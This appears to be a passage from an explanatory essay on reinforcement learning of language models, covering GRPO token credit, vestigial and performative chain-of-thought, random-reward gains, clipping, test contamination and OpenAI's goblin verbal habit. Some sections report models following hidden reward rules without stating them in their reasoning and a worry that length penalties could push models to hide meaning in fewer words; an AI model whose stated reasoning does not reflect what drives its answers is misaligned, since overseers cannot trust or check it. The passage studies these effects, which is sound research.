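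### Updates with and without the failures

The most informative comparison for the question of superstition changes only whether wrong completions affect the update. Cheng and colleagues made two separate updates from the same batch and the same saved copy of the model. One was ordinary GRPO. The other set the advantage of every wrong completion to zero, so only the right ones had any effect. They then sorted the tokens into groups, mostly by part of speech, and calculated each group's share of the total gain in probability.

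The positive-only update mostly boosted template and formatting tokens, including symbols and determiners like "the". In the GRPO update, the boost shifted towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link one step of reasoning to the next. Formatting is common in both right and wrong completions, so the wrong ones are needed to show that it didn't make the difference.

However, the comparison covers single updates, and Cheng and colleagues measured the same batch they had trained on. An update on successful completions makes their tokens more likely almost automatically, whether or not the model would write those tokens more often in new answers. The result is therefore good evidence of which tokens each rule affects, but weaker evidence of which habits a model would have after thousands of updates. Part of speech is also a rough guide to usefulness, since a model can write "therefore"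 before a valid step or before nonsense.

### Do the boosted tokens help?

Cheng and colleagues tested usefulness more directly with the repeated continuations described earlier. On average, the tokens that GRPO had boosted raised the chance of success more than the tokens it had suppressed, in both correct and incorrect completions. GRPO can therefore boost a useful step in a failed answer, even though it penalizes the answer as a whole.

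The gap was widest among the roughly 40 per cent of tokens where the model had been least certain what to write. Including tokens the model was nearly sure of narrowed the gap, because training barely changes their probabilities. The gap also grew when Cheng and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 96, and when they raised the number of completions per problem from one to eight. With more samples, the pushes on shared tokens have more chances to cancel out.

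In these comparisons of sample size, the gaps in success probability are on the order of thousandths. If the success rate is near one half, the difference between the rates for two sets of 256 continuations has a standard error of about 0.04, so the estimate for any single token is mostly noise. The gap shows up only in averages over a great many tokens. GRPO tends to favour helpful tokens, but the tendency is so slight that many useless ones still become more likely in any given update.

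### When nearly every answer is right or wrong

The cancelling depends on having both successes and failures. When nearly all or nearly none of the completions were right, the gap shrank and sometimes turned negative, meaning GRPO was boosting tokens that helped less than the ones it suppressed.

If seven of the eight completions in a group are right, the average score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each right completion gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one gets about −2.65, so training strongly pushes down every token in the wrong completion. If a stock phrase appears in four of the right completions and happens to be missing from the wrong one, it gets a net push of about +1.5 because of a single failure.

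Cheng and colleagues also deliberately kept the pushes from cancelling within an update by putting right and wrong completions into separate mini-batches, and performance dropped substantially. They then tried two changes meant to preserve the cancelling. One keeps all completions of a problem in the same mini-batch. The other collects completions until the batch contains enough successes and enough failures, and discards some of the surplus. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across six mathematics tests.

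| Model | Standard GRPO | Each problem kept together | Successes and failures balanced | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain was 7.2 points on the 7B model, partly because standard training of that model collapsed and the two changes kept it stable. On the 4B model they added only 1.7 points. The gains are consistent with the cancelling explanation, but smoother updates might also improve training for other reasons.

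Most of the theory describes only the model's last layer, and the test that left tokens out of the update used a simpler optimizer than real training does. All the experiments used mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. If a reward model were biased toward a format, the updates that raise and lower that format's probability would not cancel out.

### Giving some tokens less credit

Other researchers have tried to decide in advance which tokens deserve less credit. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Implausible Tokens Get Reinforced*, focused on very unlikely tokens. In one completion that reached the right answer, they found unnecessary table formatting, a broken formula, the stray word "Daisy" and scraps of irrelevant text. They call the undeserved credit given to such tokens "positive-credit contamination".

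To isolate the problem, Lou and colleagues simulated a learner that makes a series of independent choices, each with its own reward. One version credited each choice based on its own reward. The other credited every choice based on the total reward, as GRPO does. Separate credit always led to more reward, and the gap widened when the series was longer, good choices were scarcer or the groups were smaller.

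Their method, Tail-Aware Credit Calibration, reduces the positive credit of tokens that are surprising even after allowing for how undecided the model was. It calculates

risk = −log p − H + log α

Here p is the token's probability, H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and α is 0.01. When one next word is almost certain, H is close to 0 and any token with a probability below 0.01 counts as risky. When ten words are equally likely, H is log 10 and the threshold drops to 0.001. A token with a probability of 0.001 would keep about 19 per cent of its positive credit in the first case and all of it in the second.

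On three models, the method raised average accuracy across eight tests by 2.6 to 3.1 points over standard GRPO. This suggests that stray tokens add harmful noise to training. It is weaker evidence that they would otherwise have become more common, because a stray word with no effect on the answer also appears in wrong completions, where it loses credit. The method still gives full credit to common habits, such as a greeting the model writes most of the time, because they are not surprising.

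*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) looked at more ordinary words. The study recalculated the probability of every token in 400 completions twice without changing the text, once after telling the model that the solution was brilliant and correct, and once after telling it that the solution was terrible and wrong. The probabilities of 82 to 85 per cent of tokens barely changed either time. Of the tokens whose probabilities did change both times, more than 91 per cent moved in the same direction both times, so the shifts contained little information about whether an answer was right.

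Large shifts fell mostly on words such as "But", "So", "Let", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and signs such as the equals sign hardly moved. He and colleagues concluded that the shifts identify surface-form words that the model could easily replace. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation, cuts the credit of these tokens by up to 20 per cent and rescales the rest so that the completion's total stays the same. On both models they trained, it beat standard GRPO on all five mathematics tests. It raised the 1.7B model's score on one competition set from 36.7 to 43.6 per cent.

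However, raising the credit of the same words by up to 20 per cent also gave better results than standard GRPO, though training was less stable. The benefit therefore can't come entirely from removing undeserved credit. When He and colleagues set the maximum cut in credit to 50 or 100 per cent, training collapsed and the reward fell to almost zero. A model needs words like "So" and "But" to write coherent text, even though they may matter little to any one calculation.

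In another variant, He and colleagues let the shifts determine whether training made the most sensitive tokens more or less likely, regardless of whether the answer was right. This reversed the direction of credit for only 1.5 to 5 per cent of tokens, but within about 30 updates the model was repeating words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit. Surface words can evidently take over quickly if training mostly reinforces them, whereas in standard GRPO wrong answers counteract that reinforcement.

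Cheng and colleagues count linking words as part of the reasoning, whereas He and colleagues treat "Therefore" as surface form. Neither label shows whether a particular word helped. Sampling many continuations could show this, but doing so for every token would take far too much computation.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) covers tasks with several rewards for one output. In its example, a database query selects the wrong column, but its other rewards outweigh the penalty, so even the wrong column gets positive credit. The proposed method compares the model's predictions with and without the information a checker uses, such as the database's error message, and assigns each reward mainly to the tokens whose predictions change most. He and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since the tokens that shifted most in their tests were mostly replaceable words. An error message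 about a short query may still locate the mistake better than a general verdict on a long solution.

### Reasoning that may no longer be needed

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. In some tasks this text makes up most of the output. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) studied models that take actions to do tasks such as solving puzzles or shopping on a website. When every token received equal credit, reasoning tokens dominated the updates, although a few action tokens mostly decided the outcome.

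In a 2025 post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (reinforcement learning), Caleb Biddulph argued that much of a model's reasoning may not contribute to the answer and may survive as a leftover of training, like a vestigial organ in evolution. He had previously assumed that training would make reasoning efficient, so that every token would be useful. He was fairly confident in the post's general picture but warned that parts of it might be significantly wrong.

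His main example comes from an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues. A model read loan applications, wrote out its reasoning and recommended approval or rejection. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. At first, the model approved some Canadians by chance, perhaps after reasoning about something else, and earned the reward. Training then strengthened both the approval and the reasoning before it. Once the model had learned the rule, it could write that the applicant was Canadian and then approve, or approve based on the application without mentioning nationality. Both ways earned the same reward, so training didn't favour reasoning that mentioned the rule.

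If the model had learned to apply the hidden rule directly, it should be able to follow the rule without reasoning first. At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the trained model begin its reply with the recommendation. The model had followed the rule 99.5 per cent of the time with its reasoning. When it gave the recommendation first, it followed the rule 73.6 per cent of the time under the original instructions, which asked for reasoning, and 81.3 per cent under instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

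Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributed the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the reasoning may also have contributed to the model's accuracy. If the rule approves about half of the applicants, a model that guesses will follow it about 50 per cent of the time. In that case, without its reasoning, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its lead over guessing.

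### Surviving without pressure or growing by accident

Reasoning that no longer helps may have spread because it once helped, or because it happened to accompany success. Only the second would be superstitious. Arditi and colleagues' experiments with other hidden rules show how the first can happen. Training tended to make mentions of the relevant fact more common when they initially accompanied right answers, and rarer when they accompanied wrong ones.

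One rule was to approve applicants only if their net income was negative. A model that writes about income will usually reject these people and lose the reward, while a model distracted by an applicant's master's degree may approve them. Suppose that early in training, the model is right 60 per cent of the time when it mentions the degree and 40 per cent when it does not. ΔP is then 0.2, so mentions of degrees become more common. This growth isn't superstitious, because the reward does depend on mentioning the degree at this stage, even though the degree looks irrelevant.

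Later, the model learns to apply the rule directly and is right 99.5 per cent of the time whether or not it mentions the degree, so ΔP is zero. In GRPO with groups of eight, about 96 per cent of groups would contain only right answers and would contribute nothing to training. Mentions of the degree would stay about as common as before, because training would put almost no pressure on them in either direction.

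With accidental reward, by contrast, the text would become more common while ΔP was zero, because it happened to appear in more of the successes. Biddulph's account of the earliest updates, in which training ingrains whatever reasoning accompanies a lucky approval, seems to describe this kind of growth. However, the same reasoning should accompany unlucky approvals of Americans equally often, so on average it should not become more common.

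To find accidental growth, an experimenter would have to track how often the text appears from the first update onward and estimate ΔP during training. Arditi tested only the finished model, so the result is evidence that much of the reasoning had become unnecessary, but not of how it arose.

### Would a length penalty remove it?

One reader of the post objected that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalised length, rewarded only outcomes and used examples like those in the test. Some models, such as DeepSeek's R1, had no length penalty and learned to reason at excessive length. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably work, but advised against it because it might encourage a model to hide more meaning in fewer words.

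The objection is strong because a penalty lowers the reward for useless text regardless of luck. Suppose each token lowers the reward by 0.0001, so a useless ten-token phrase lowers it by 0.001. In the earlier illustration, the accumulated effect of a difference this size was about as large as the typical chance drift after 1,000 updates. After 4,000 updates, it would be about twice as large as the drift, because drift grows more slowly than the effect of a constant push.

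In GRPO, the length penalty would also keep working after the model had learned the task. Eight right answers of different lengths would get different rewards, so their advantages would not all be zero. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is tiny if the rewards differ only by length, so small differences in length would produce advantages about as large as those that normally separate right answers from wrong ones. This pressure could also remove useful reasoning if the model could usually answer correctly without it.

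The objection and the vestigial account are compatible. If a small penalty removes the text, that would suggest the text had persisted because training had not discouraged it, but it would not show how the text became common.

### Later tests of whether reasoning is used

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much models relied on their reasoning before and after training with right-or-wrong rewards. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once and compared the probability of its original answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. They averaged the differences into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning. If the probability is the same at every cut, the score is 0. If it jumps from 10 to 90 per cent halfway through, the score is about 0.18,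 assuming the formula uses natural logarithms.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B trained on 40 kinds of automatically graded puzzles and problems. The score for reliance on reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On matrix tasks, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the question. On a set of geometry tasks, it wrote concrete calculations and relied on them more after training. If the model relied on its reasoning for a task at the start, it tended to do so at the end too.

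Yu and colleagues then trained separate models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to check, these models did about as well as the models that reasoned, averaging about 5 percentage points higher. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were about 18 points more accurate. This is stronger evidence than the loan test because the models without reasoning were trained in that format, so the format was not new.

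Reasoning could have helped on some tasks where the model did not use it. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores close to zero and, before reward training, showed the model a stronger model's worked explanations without the final answers. With 64 or more explanations, the score rose to about 0.4 during reward training, compared with about 0.05 without them. Accuracy also rose, from roughly 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent with larger numbers of explanations. The model had apparently relied on shortcuts because it rarely produced good reasoning that the reward could strengthen.

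Where a task requires written steps, rewarding the final answer can be enough to produce them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves this for a very simple model that must trace a path through a network of points, if training includes enough easy examples. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from models' reasoning and found them necessary in 74 to 88 per cent of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. For several general-purpose models, the figure was below 18 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, but the models also differ in size, data and other training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

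The usefulness of reasoning can also change within one completion. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the reasoning's influence on the answer typically fades 70 to 85 per cent of the way through. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut reasoning short in eight open models across seven sets of problems. The later text was mostly padding when the answer was simple and the model had settled on it early, but on problems that needed more calculation, cutting it removed useful reasoning.

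These tests can underestimate how much a model uses its reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines the possibility that a model reading finished reasoning mostly copies the answer stated in it, even if it needed the earlier steps to reach that answer. An experimenter who corrupts an early step but leaves the last line intact may then see no change and wrongly conclude that the step was useless. Yu and colleagues' method is less prone to this error because cutting the reasoning off early also removes the stated answer. If anything, a model that merely copied the last line would score higher on their measure, which makes the low scores more convincing.

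## What happens when the reward does not depend on the output?

Scoring a language model's answers without looking at them is like feeding an animal by the clock. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did almost exactly this when they trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems and scored each completion 1 or 0 at random. A right answer was no more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one, so ΔP was zero for every word, format and method, yet one model became much better at mathematics.

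### Training on a coin toss

That model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems, before training. Shao and colleagues trained separate copies of it for 300 steps, with 16 completions per training problem, and varied only the reward rule between copies.

| Reward | Completions that scored 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
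| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's commonest answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from true rewards. The gain from rewarding wrong answers makes some sense because those answers came from the model's own attempts. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right answer, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound. This can't explain the gain from the coin toss.

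A constant reward would match Skinner's clock better than a random one, but GRPO's group baseline cancels it. When Shao and colleagues set the chance of a reward to zero, the model did not change, as expected. With chances of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001, accuracy fluctuated for a while and then rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about one group in 63 contains a rewarded completion. That completion gets an advantage of about 3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each, regardless of what the completions contain.

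Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, including Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and most did not benefit. Random and incorrect rewards usually either made no difference to the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one.

Other research also suggests that models usually learn nothing from rewards that carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, describes a study in which Qwen2.5-7B learned well even when the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions. It reached 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, against 75.85 per cent with correct rewards. When the experimenters reversed half, the rewards carried no information and the model did not learn.

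### Programs that nobody ran

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a short Python program in the middle of a solution and then writes what the program would print, although it cannot run the code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. When asked for the distance between two points, the model wrote such a program and gave the output correctly to 15 decimal places.

Before training, 65.0 per cent of the model's answers contained code. With random rewards, the share rose gradually to 95.6 per cent, while with most of the other rewards it reached about 90 per cent within 15 steps. With true rewards, it also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

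The table gives the results before training for the four models that wrote code. The other models in the comparison never did.

| Model | Answers with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

(For the first model, Shao and colleagues also give 35 and 29 per cent as the accuracy without code, but only 28 per cent fits its overall score.)

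A model might write code mainly on problems it finds easy, so these differences alone do not show that code helps. Shao and colleagues therefore made the models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of two Llama models by 21.6 and 28.6. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, much of what reward training does for the Qwen models is make them use their code reasoning more.

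Code is only part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any completion containing the word "python". The format reward then stopped working for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. The researchers suspect that training also brings out other useful habits, such as less repetition.

The increase in code under random reward looks superstitious by the definition used here, because the reward did not depend on the code. Code happened to be useful for getting right answers, but a coin toss set the reward whether or not the answer was right.

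Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting point. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random reward did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, listing *Spurious Rewards* first, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that reward training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat careful prompting, which requires no training.

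### Clipping as a hidden push

Random rewards raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, so on average they should not favour code. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, a safety limit in the training software, makes random rewards push the model in one direction.

GRPO generates a batch of completions and usually updates the model on it several times (eight in this experiment). By the later updates, the model differs from the version that generated the text, and clipping keeps this difference small. For each token, the software divides the current probability by the probability when the token was generated. With a clipping setting of 0.2, it stops pushing the token's probability up once this ratio passes 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below 0.8.

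Clipping pulls a token back towards its starting probability. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it, and the first few updates happen to raise it to 0.62, a ratio of 1.24. The coin tosses still produce positive and negative advantages equally often, but clipping now removes the effect of the positive ones, so the probability tends to fall. If chance had lowered it to 0.38 instead, only the positive advantages would have an effect, and the probability would tend to rise.

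For very likely tokens, this pull works in only one direction. A token that started at 0.85 can rise freely, because its upper limit is 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1, but clipping pulls it back up if it falls below 0.68. A token that started at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so even a small rise triggers the downward pull. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping makes a model do more of what it already tends to do. This would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tends to write useful code, but would do little for models without a useful tendency to amplify.

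Their main evidence is a set of runs with clipping turned off. With clipping, the model's average token probability and its use of code both rose, and accuracy improved by about 21 points. Without clipping, neither code use nor accuracy rose reliably. However, two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, leaving less opportunity for any change. When they removed clipping from the software directly and repeated the run with different random draws, the results varied widely, and some runs improved a great deal.

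Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found more evidence against this explanation. They trained the same model several times on the same data with similar settings. Accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. Tokens passed the upper limit about 0.1 per cent of the time, and never more than 0.2 per cent.

Chen and colleagues calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least about 17 times the size of the correction from clipping. This ratio alone does not rule out clipping as the cause of the gains, because random pushes mostly cancel while a constant one adds up. If the ratio were exactly 17 and the correction always pointed the same way, the accumulated correction would exceed the typical sum of the random pushes after about 17², or 289, completions. The repeated runs are better evidence because they show that the gains do not require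 clipping.

Clipping may still affect how varied the model's outputs are. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the outputs became more predictable with clipping and more varied without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* traces this to the two limits, since under random reward the upper limit makes outputs more predictable and the lower one makes them more varied. Greater predictability fits the idea that clipping strengthens existing habits, but Chen and colleagues found that accuracy could rise or fall in either case.

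Even so, Shao and colleagues have become more confident in their explanation. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but their revised abstract of February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation. They also write that gains from random reward do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

### Test problems the model had already read

A model that was trained on the test problems before may only need to retrieve stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for this by showing models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.60 per cent of cases, and Llama did so in 3.80 per cent. This is strong evidence that Qwen's original training data included many of the problems, which would explain why the two model families responded so differently.

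If this explanation is right, the gains should shrink on new problems, and they did. Shao and colleagues also used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. On the 2024 questions, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after the model's training data ended, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

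However, the model had apparently learned more than a list of answers. Shao and colleagues report that it remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers would not allow. But when they replaced the original wording with a new story, it stopped writing code. It may have learned methods for familiar types of problem without learning to reason flexibly.

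*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that certain layers switch the model from reasoning to memorised answers. Its analysis counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But better use of code would produce the same pattern, so the analysis assumes the contamination it needs to show.

Contamination also does not explain why rewards assigned by coin toss bring out stored answers or methods, although it does explain why the model has them.

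### Do strong models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that a model gains from random reward if it is already good at the training problems. Suppose n of 16 completions are right. With correct scoring, the advantages of the right completions add up to n(16 − n)/16 before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. This total is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if fourteen are. They call the reduction in this total under random reward the damage, and show that its average is also n(16 − n)/16. They argue that the damage is smaller for strong models, which are therefore more likely to improve.

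The average damage equals the whole of the correct signal, whatever the value of n, so on average neither a strong model nor a weak one is left with any push towards right answers. A strong model loses less only because its correct signal was smaller to begin with. The formula is also symmetrical, so the average damage is the same for a model with two right answers in 16 as for one with fourteen. The formula explains why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less, since the damage varies less from group to group when nearly all the answers are right, but it doesn't explain why accuracy should rise.

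Chen and colleagues' experiments fit the proposal better than the formula does. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved under random reward, though the basic Llama models had not. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but training became unstable around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when the training problems were much harder. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also failed to improve, although Shao and colleagues had seen it gain on MATH-500 after a slow start.

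These results show that the effect is not limited to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also take them as evidence against contamination, but this is doubtful because they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the basic Llama and the model used to train the improved version.

### The same text and the same coin tosses

A model's strength affects both the text it writes and what it can learn from that text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects using two versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during its original training. The earlier version was saved at the end of a long stage on mostly web text. The later one was trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective mixture that included task-focused material.

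Each version wrote a set of completions, and Mao and colleagues scored them at random. Both versions then trained on both sets, with 16 pairs of runs per set. Within a pair, the two versions saw the same completions with the same scores.

| Version that wrote the text | Version that learned | Accuracy at the start (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
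| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from either set of completions. The quality of the completions cannot explain this difference, because both versions learned from the same ones. Quality may still matter, since both versions gained more on average from the later version's completions.

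The averages conceal large differences between runs. When the later version learned from the earlier version's text, one lucky run accounted for nearly the whole effect. It gained 66.5 points, and the gains of all 16 runs total about 72, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. When the later version learned from its own text, the gains were much more widespread, averaging nearly 12 points even without the best run.

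Chance drift in a model with unused ability might produce this pattern. A model that solves 13.5 per cent of the problems can lose at most 13.5 percentage points but can gain far more, so undirected changes could raise the average across runs. The earlier version had just as much room to improve but apparently less unused ability. The experiment does not show why particular runs succeeded, so this explanation remains tentative.

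In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a slightly later version of the model on meaningless strings of random tokens instead of problems. When they kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The instruction contained no mathematics to learn from, so it probably worked by prompting the model to produce mathematical reasoning, some of which the coin-toss rewards then strengthened.

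Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far a model can improve under a given kind and amount of training. Early in OLMo-2's development, even true rewards barely helped. Later, true rewards worked but random ones did little. After the model had trained on the task-focused text, some random-reward runs reached high accuracy. The gains also appeared on synthetically generated problems, which is good evidence that leaked test questions are not the whole explanation. But the most striking results are the best of many runs, and picking the best run requires the correct answers, which the random reward didn't use, so the average gains are a fairer measure of what random reward does by itself.

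Free reward therefore seems mainly to amplify what a model can already do. Models that never wrote code did not start, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote it in two-thirds of its answers, ended up writing it in nearly all of them. Mao and colleagues' best runs show that the amplified ability can also be one the model rarely used before. Skinner's feedback loop likewise strengthens whatever the bird is already doing. Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons instead dropped the behaviour that most often accompanied food and began to peck, but pigeons also peck without training. There is no good evidence that free reward created a new behaviour in models or pigeons.

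### Right answers reached by guessing

Even when the reward depends on the right answer, luck can earn it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks a letter without reasoning will be right a quarter of the time. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, estimate the share of such successes with a simple formula:

p = r + (1 − r) × g

Here p is the chance of a right answer, r is the chance that the model reaches it by reasoning, and g is the chance that a guess is right when reasoning fails. If r and g are both 0.25, p is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44, and guesses account for 43 per cent of the right answers. If r is 0.1 and g is still 0.25, guesses account for 69 per cent.

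In a group of 16, a single success gets an advantage of about 3.87, whereas each success gets 1 if half the group is right. A lucky guess on a hard question can therefore count nearly four times as much as a well-reasoned answer on an easier one.

Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding lucky guesses teaches models to guess, but the average effect should be smaller than they suggest. If every completion in a group is a guess, the effects of the lucky and unlucky ones cancel out on average. If some completions reason properly, they succeed more often than the guesses, so guessing has a negative ΔP and should become rarer. Lucky guesses still add noise, which GRPO amplifies most when successes are scarce.

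The problem may also affect ordinary mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that 55.95 per cent of the problems in a common training set have answers from a limited range, such as whole numbers between −10 and 10. The share was 69.2 per cent for the easiest problems and 45.9 per cent for the hardest. But a limited range can still be large, and a random guess would be right on only about 1.5 per cent of the whole set, based on a weighted average of their estimates for each type of answer.

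A model choosing at random among the ten most common answers would score about 2 per cent, not the 20.6 per cent they report. The most common answer, 2, is correct for only 2.69 per cent of the problems, so 20.6 per cent must be the combined share of all ten.

Wang and colleagues' correction, SignBalance, gives every right answer an advantage of +1, however rare right answers are, and penalizes the wrong answers so that the group's advantages sum to zero. With one right answer in 16, each wrong one gets −1/15. With fifteen right, the single wrong answer gets −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. SignBalance does not distinguish guesses from reasoned answers, so it reduces the credit for all rare successes, including reasoned ones.

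On a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, SignBalance averaged 36.61 per cent accuracy over eight tests, compared with 34.24 for GRPO and 36.27 for DAPO, another variant of GRPO. SignBalance's largest gain over GRPO was on SAT mathematics questions, where accuracy rose from 65.62 to 71.88 per cent. The SAT scores are all multiples of 1/64, so the test probably had 64 questions, which would make the gain about four questions. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 56.60 to 53.60 per cent, a loss of fifteen questions.

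With a 3B model, SignBalance gained 0.98 points on average over a different set of eight tests and no longer lost accuracy on MATH-500. It also did better than a comparable method at training a model to search for information, where a completion can reach the right answer after pointless searches and still get full credit. These results fit the idea that lucky successes do some harm. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how much the models' reasoning improved, so the gains could also come from smaller and steadier updates on hard problems.

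## Where do the verbal habits of language models come from?

Researchers who assign rewards by coin toss know that the rewards do not depend on the output. Commercial chatbots are harder to study, because outsiders can count how often a model uses a word but rarely learn what its training rewarded. In April 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published an unusually detailed account of one habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins.

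### The goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked them to check for those too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI gives no starting frequency, and the increase did not look especially alarming at the time.

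By early 2026 the habit was easy to notice. Oks (2026), in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, describes a programmer who counted more than twenty unprompted mentions of goblins in a single session. After mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and "unapologetically nerdy". This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The instructions alone could account for some of this, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins more often.

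OpenAI then compared reinforcement-learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favouring the outputs with those words. If each of 21 datasets had been equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour those outputs about 1.3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided that the datasets were reasonably independent.

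Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. It added an instruction against creature metaphors to Codex, its coding tool.

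### Reward, transfer and copying

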